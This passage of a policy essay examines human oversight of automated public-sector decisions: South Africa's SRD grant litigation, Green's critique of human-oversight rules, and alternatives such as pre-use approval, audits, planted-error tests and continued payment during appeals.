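The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) that several were unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated checks. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) says the court found that the checks were designed to exclude eligible people, though this is IEJ's own summary of a case it won. Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting one-off gifts as income, and gradually raise both the grant and the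 income limit.

He also required the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025). Without new evidence, someone whose record is out of date can only ask an official to review the same record again. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' argument that the databases had a 33 percent error rate and that 99 percent of appeals failed. Critics of Medicare Advantage make the opposite complaint, that most appeals succeed. Both complaints can be justified, because the success rate depends on what evidence people may submit as well as on how many of the original decisions were wrong.

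Twala gave the government leave to appeal, citing the case's complexity (GroundUp, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing in August 2026, the government's lawyer said about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

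He has a point about processing everyone by hand. Five minutes a month for each of 15 million people comes to 1.25 million hours, the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff. But about 8.5 million of them receive the grant, so reviewing only the rest would take roughly 3,600. Reviewing only those who dispute a particular deposit would presumably take far fewer. Treasury's warning that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year is about a larger grant and a higher income limit, so it is little evidence of what fairer checks would cost.

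The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026), and the government has put its plan for permanent income support on hold until the court rules. More than four years after the regulations took effect, applicants do not know whether the checks are lawful.

### Green's argument against human oversight

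Green's survey of 41 policies found three approaches. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk assessments for courts and child protection. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. His argument against all three approaches has four premises and a conclusion:

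1. The policies let governments use risky systems on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The condition therefore does not prevent the harms that led policymakers to impose it.
4. It still reassures the public, and it shifts responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the staff who use it.
5. Human oversight policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, and governments should stop relying on them.

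The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* illustrates the first premise. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which is what worried the court.

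Most of the argument depends on the second premise, and newer field trials have weakened it. In Colorado, staff who could see a score and were free to ignore it probably protected children better than staff without one. The judge in Dane County made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. The claim that people cannot oversee these systems is therefore too strong. But the bail judges in Angelova's study mostly made things worse when they overrode the algorithm, as Green would expect. The Colorado trial also measured children's later injuries, not how many wrong scores the teams caught. The policies assume that people will reliably catch a score's errors, and a team can use a score well without doing that.

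Green's proposal allows for successes like this. He wants governments to presume that human oversight will not work until an agency has evidence that it does. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he asks for, so it supports his remedy, even though it counts against his second premise as a general claim.

He also argues that even perfect reviewers could not fix an unjust system, and this argument does not depend on the second premise. A perfect reviewer at the Dutch tax administration would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

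There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Allegheny County said that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers used their discretion, but Green does not measure whether agencies adopt more bad systems when the law requires a human reviewer. Amsterdam planned to have a person check every case that Smart Check flagged, and it still dropped the model when the results were poor.

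### The moral crumple zone

Green's point about responsibility draws on work by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

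Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because a detective can look for other evidence before arresting someone. Ana's reviewer fits it better, because the reviewer may not have time to contact a payroll office but her name is on the suspension.

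Albright's findings in Kentucky seem to show the opposite, since a recommendation to release appeared to protect judges from blame. Both effects can occur in the same office. A reviewer who follows the system is safe from her manager as long as nobody outside complains. If the case becomes a scandal, the agency can tell the press that a human made the final decision. Following the recommendation then no longer protects her, and the agency avoids questions about her workload. This is a reason to be careful with laws that punish reviewers for missed errors without limiting their caseloads.

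### Evidence and approval before use

Green proposes that agencies justify a system in two stages before using it. The agency first publishes a report on whether the system is acceptable, how much discretion the decision needs, how well the system performs, and whether tests show that staff can oversee it. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is unreliable. If the decision needs little discretion and the system is reliable, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule requiring city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

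This proposal responds most directly to the critics' fourth claim, because it would require an agency to show that decisions are better with the system than without it. It would also expose a plan to use reviewers who have no time to review. But sorting decisions by how much discretion they involve is harder than it sounds, as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system found with travel expenses.

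Delay is the main drawback. If the Colorado trial's unplanned comparison is right, a year's delay there would have left roughly 30 more children among those with the most extreme harm scores. Requiring evidence before use is also circular, because the best evidence comes from field trials, which an agency cannot run without using the system. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests, first on laypeople and then on practitioners. But people's error rates vary so much between experiments that an approving body should probably treat good laboratory results as grounds for a limited randomised trial, and decide on wider use afterwards.

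### Audits of results and tests of reviewers

Regular audits of group outcomes address the third claim, because an auditor can find a disparity that no reviewer could see in her own files. These audits need data that many agencies do not hold, such as people's ethnicity or disability. The July amendment to the AI Act gives organisations a broader legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, where strictly necessary, but does not require anyone to look for it. People from minorities may reasonably object to giving a benefit agency more such data after how the Dutch tax administration used nationality data.

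An audit that measures only error rates would also miss most of the difference between Ana and her neighbour. To measure the rest, the auditor has to follow people after the decision and find out who appealed, how long a correction took and what they lost while they waited. This probably means surveys and interviews, which cost far more than a database query.

Tests with planted errors, by contrast, address the first two claims and are practical for an agency to run. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points. If 20 reviewers each handle 41 cases a day and one case in a hundred contains a planted error, the estimate for the office would take about 12 working days. An equally precise estimate for one reviewer would take around a year. Such tests are therefore better suited to judging whether an office's working conditions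 allow proper review than to ranking its staff. They take up about 1 percent of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases.

### Letting software approve but not refuse

An agency can also let software grant applications but leave every refusal to a person. Suppose a reviewer has 41 applications a day, and a program can safely approve 32 of them. She then has 50 minutes instead of 11 for each of the other nine. This helps with the second claim by giving her time to find errors, and with the third because no one loses money through a program's decision alone. The agency will pay some ineligible people, but it can limit this by checking a random sample of approvals.

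Even with the extra time, she could still defer to the program in the nine cases it declined to approve. She may even come to see them as refusals that only need her signature. If the agency used the time saved to give her four times as many files, she would be no better off.

The rule also needs care where doing nothing is the dangerous choice. In Northampton County's earlier trial, a decision not to investigate could go through without a supervisor reading the file if the score was low. Such a decision resembles an approval for the parent, but it denies help to a child who is in danger.

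### Keeping payments going during an appeal

Ana would have suffered much less if the agency had kept paying her until it had heard her side. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because they do not depend on financial need. The distinction makes some sense, since the rule matters most to people who have nothing else to live on.

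The invented agency with 100,000 claims illustrates the cost of such a rule. It flags 1,600 claims correctly and 4,900 wrongly. Suppose each claimant receives $600 a month, those with misstated claims are entitled to only $300, and a check takes two months. Paying everyone flagged during the checks would cost the agency $960,000 in overpayments, some of which it could recover. Suspending their payments would withhold $5.88 million from people whose claims were correct. The case for continuing to pay would be weaker if most flags were right or if the agency could not recover overpayments.

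This remedy addresses the third claim by reducing the loss from an error, even if reviewers review cases poorly. But it only protects something the person already has, so it doesn't help a Medicare patient waiting for a first spinal injection. It also doesn't help with a military strike, which leaves no time for an appeal.

### Banning a use

Some critics want to ban certain uses. Several American cities have stopped their police from using facial recognition, and the AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, including some predictions that a person will commit a crime. Green supports such bans where a system would be unjust even if it were accurate. A ban resolves the first two claims because an agency that may not use a system cannot shift blame for it onto human reviewers.

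The value of a ban on the third and fourth claims depends on what replaces the system. Amsterdam, for example, went back to its caseworkers, who had biases of their own. A ban on risk scores in Colorado's child protection system would probably have left more children injured. In South Africa, banning automated checks without hiring staff or simplifying the rules could delay payments to millions of people. A ban makes most sense when the objection would still hold if the system did well in a trial, as with constant surveillance of a neighbourhood, or when any feasible replacement would do less harm.

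### When institutional oversight becomes paperwork

Green's objection to human oversight can also be made against his own proposal. A published report and an approval vote may reassure people as easily as a reviewer's signature does, and there is little evidence that they prevent harm. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the requirement covered their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

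A bad model can pass every check, even at a conscientious agency. Smart Check had official and outside approval before it failed on real applicants. Dishonest officials can also feed false information into the process, as happened when the Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet.

Institutional oversight is harder to fake when it depends on results that the agency does not control, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial. An approving body could set in advance the error rate or disparity at which the agency must stop, so that officials cannot explain away a bad result after spending the money. It would also need the power to refuse approval. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, so the pilot went ahead despite its objections. A veto would have spared some applicants a wrongful investigation, though the city might then never have tested its caseworkers for bias.
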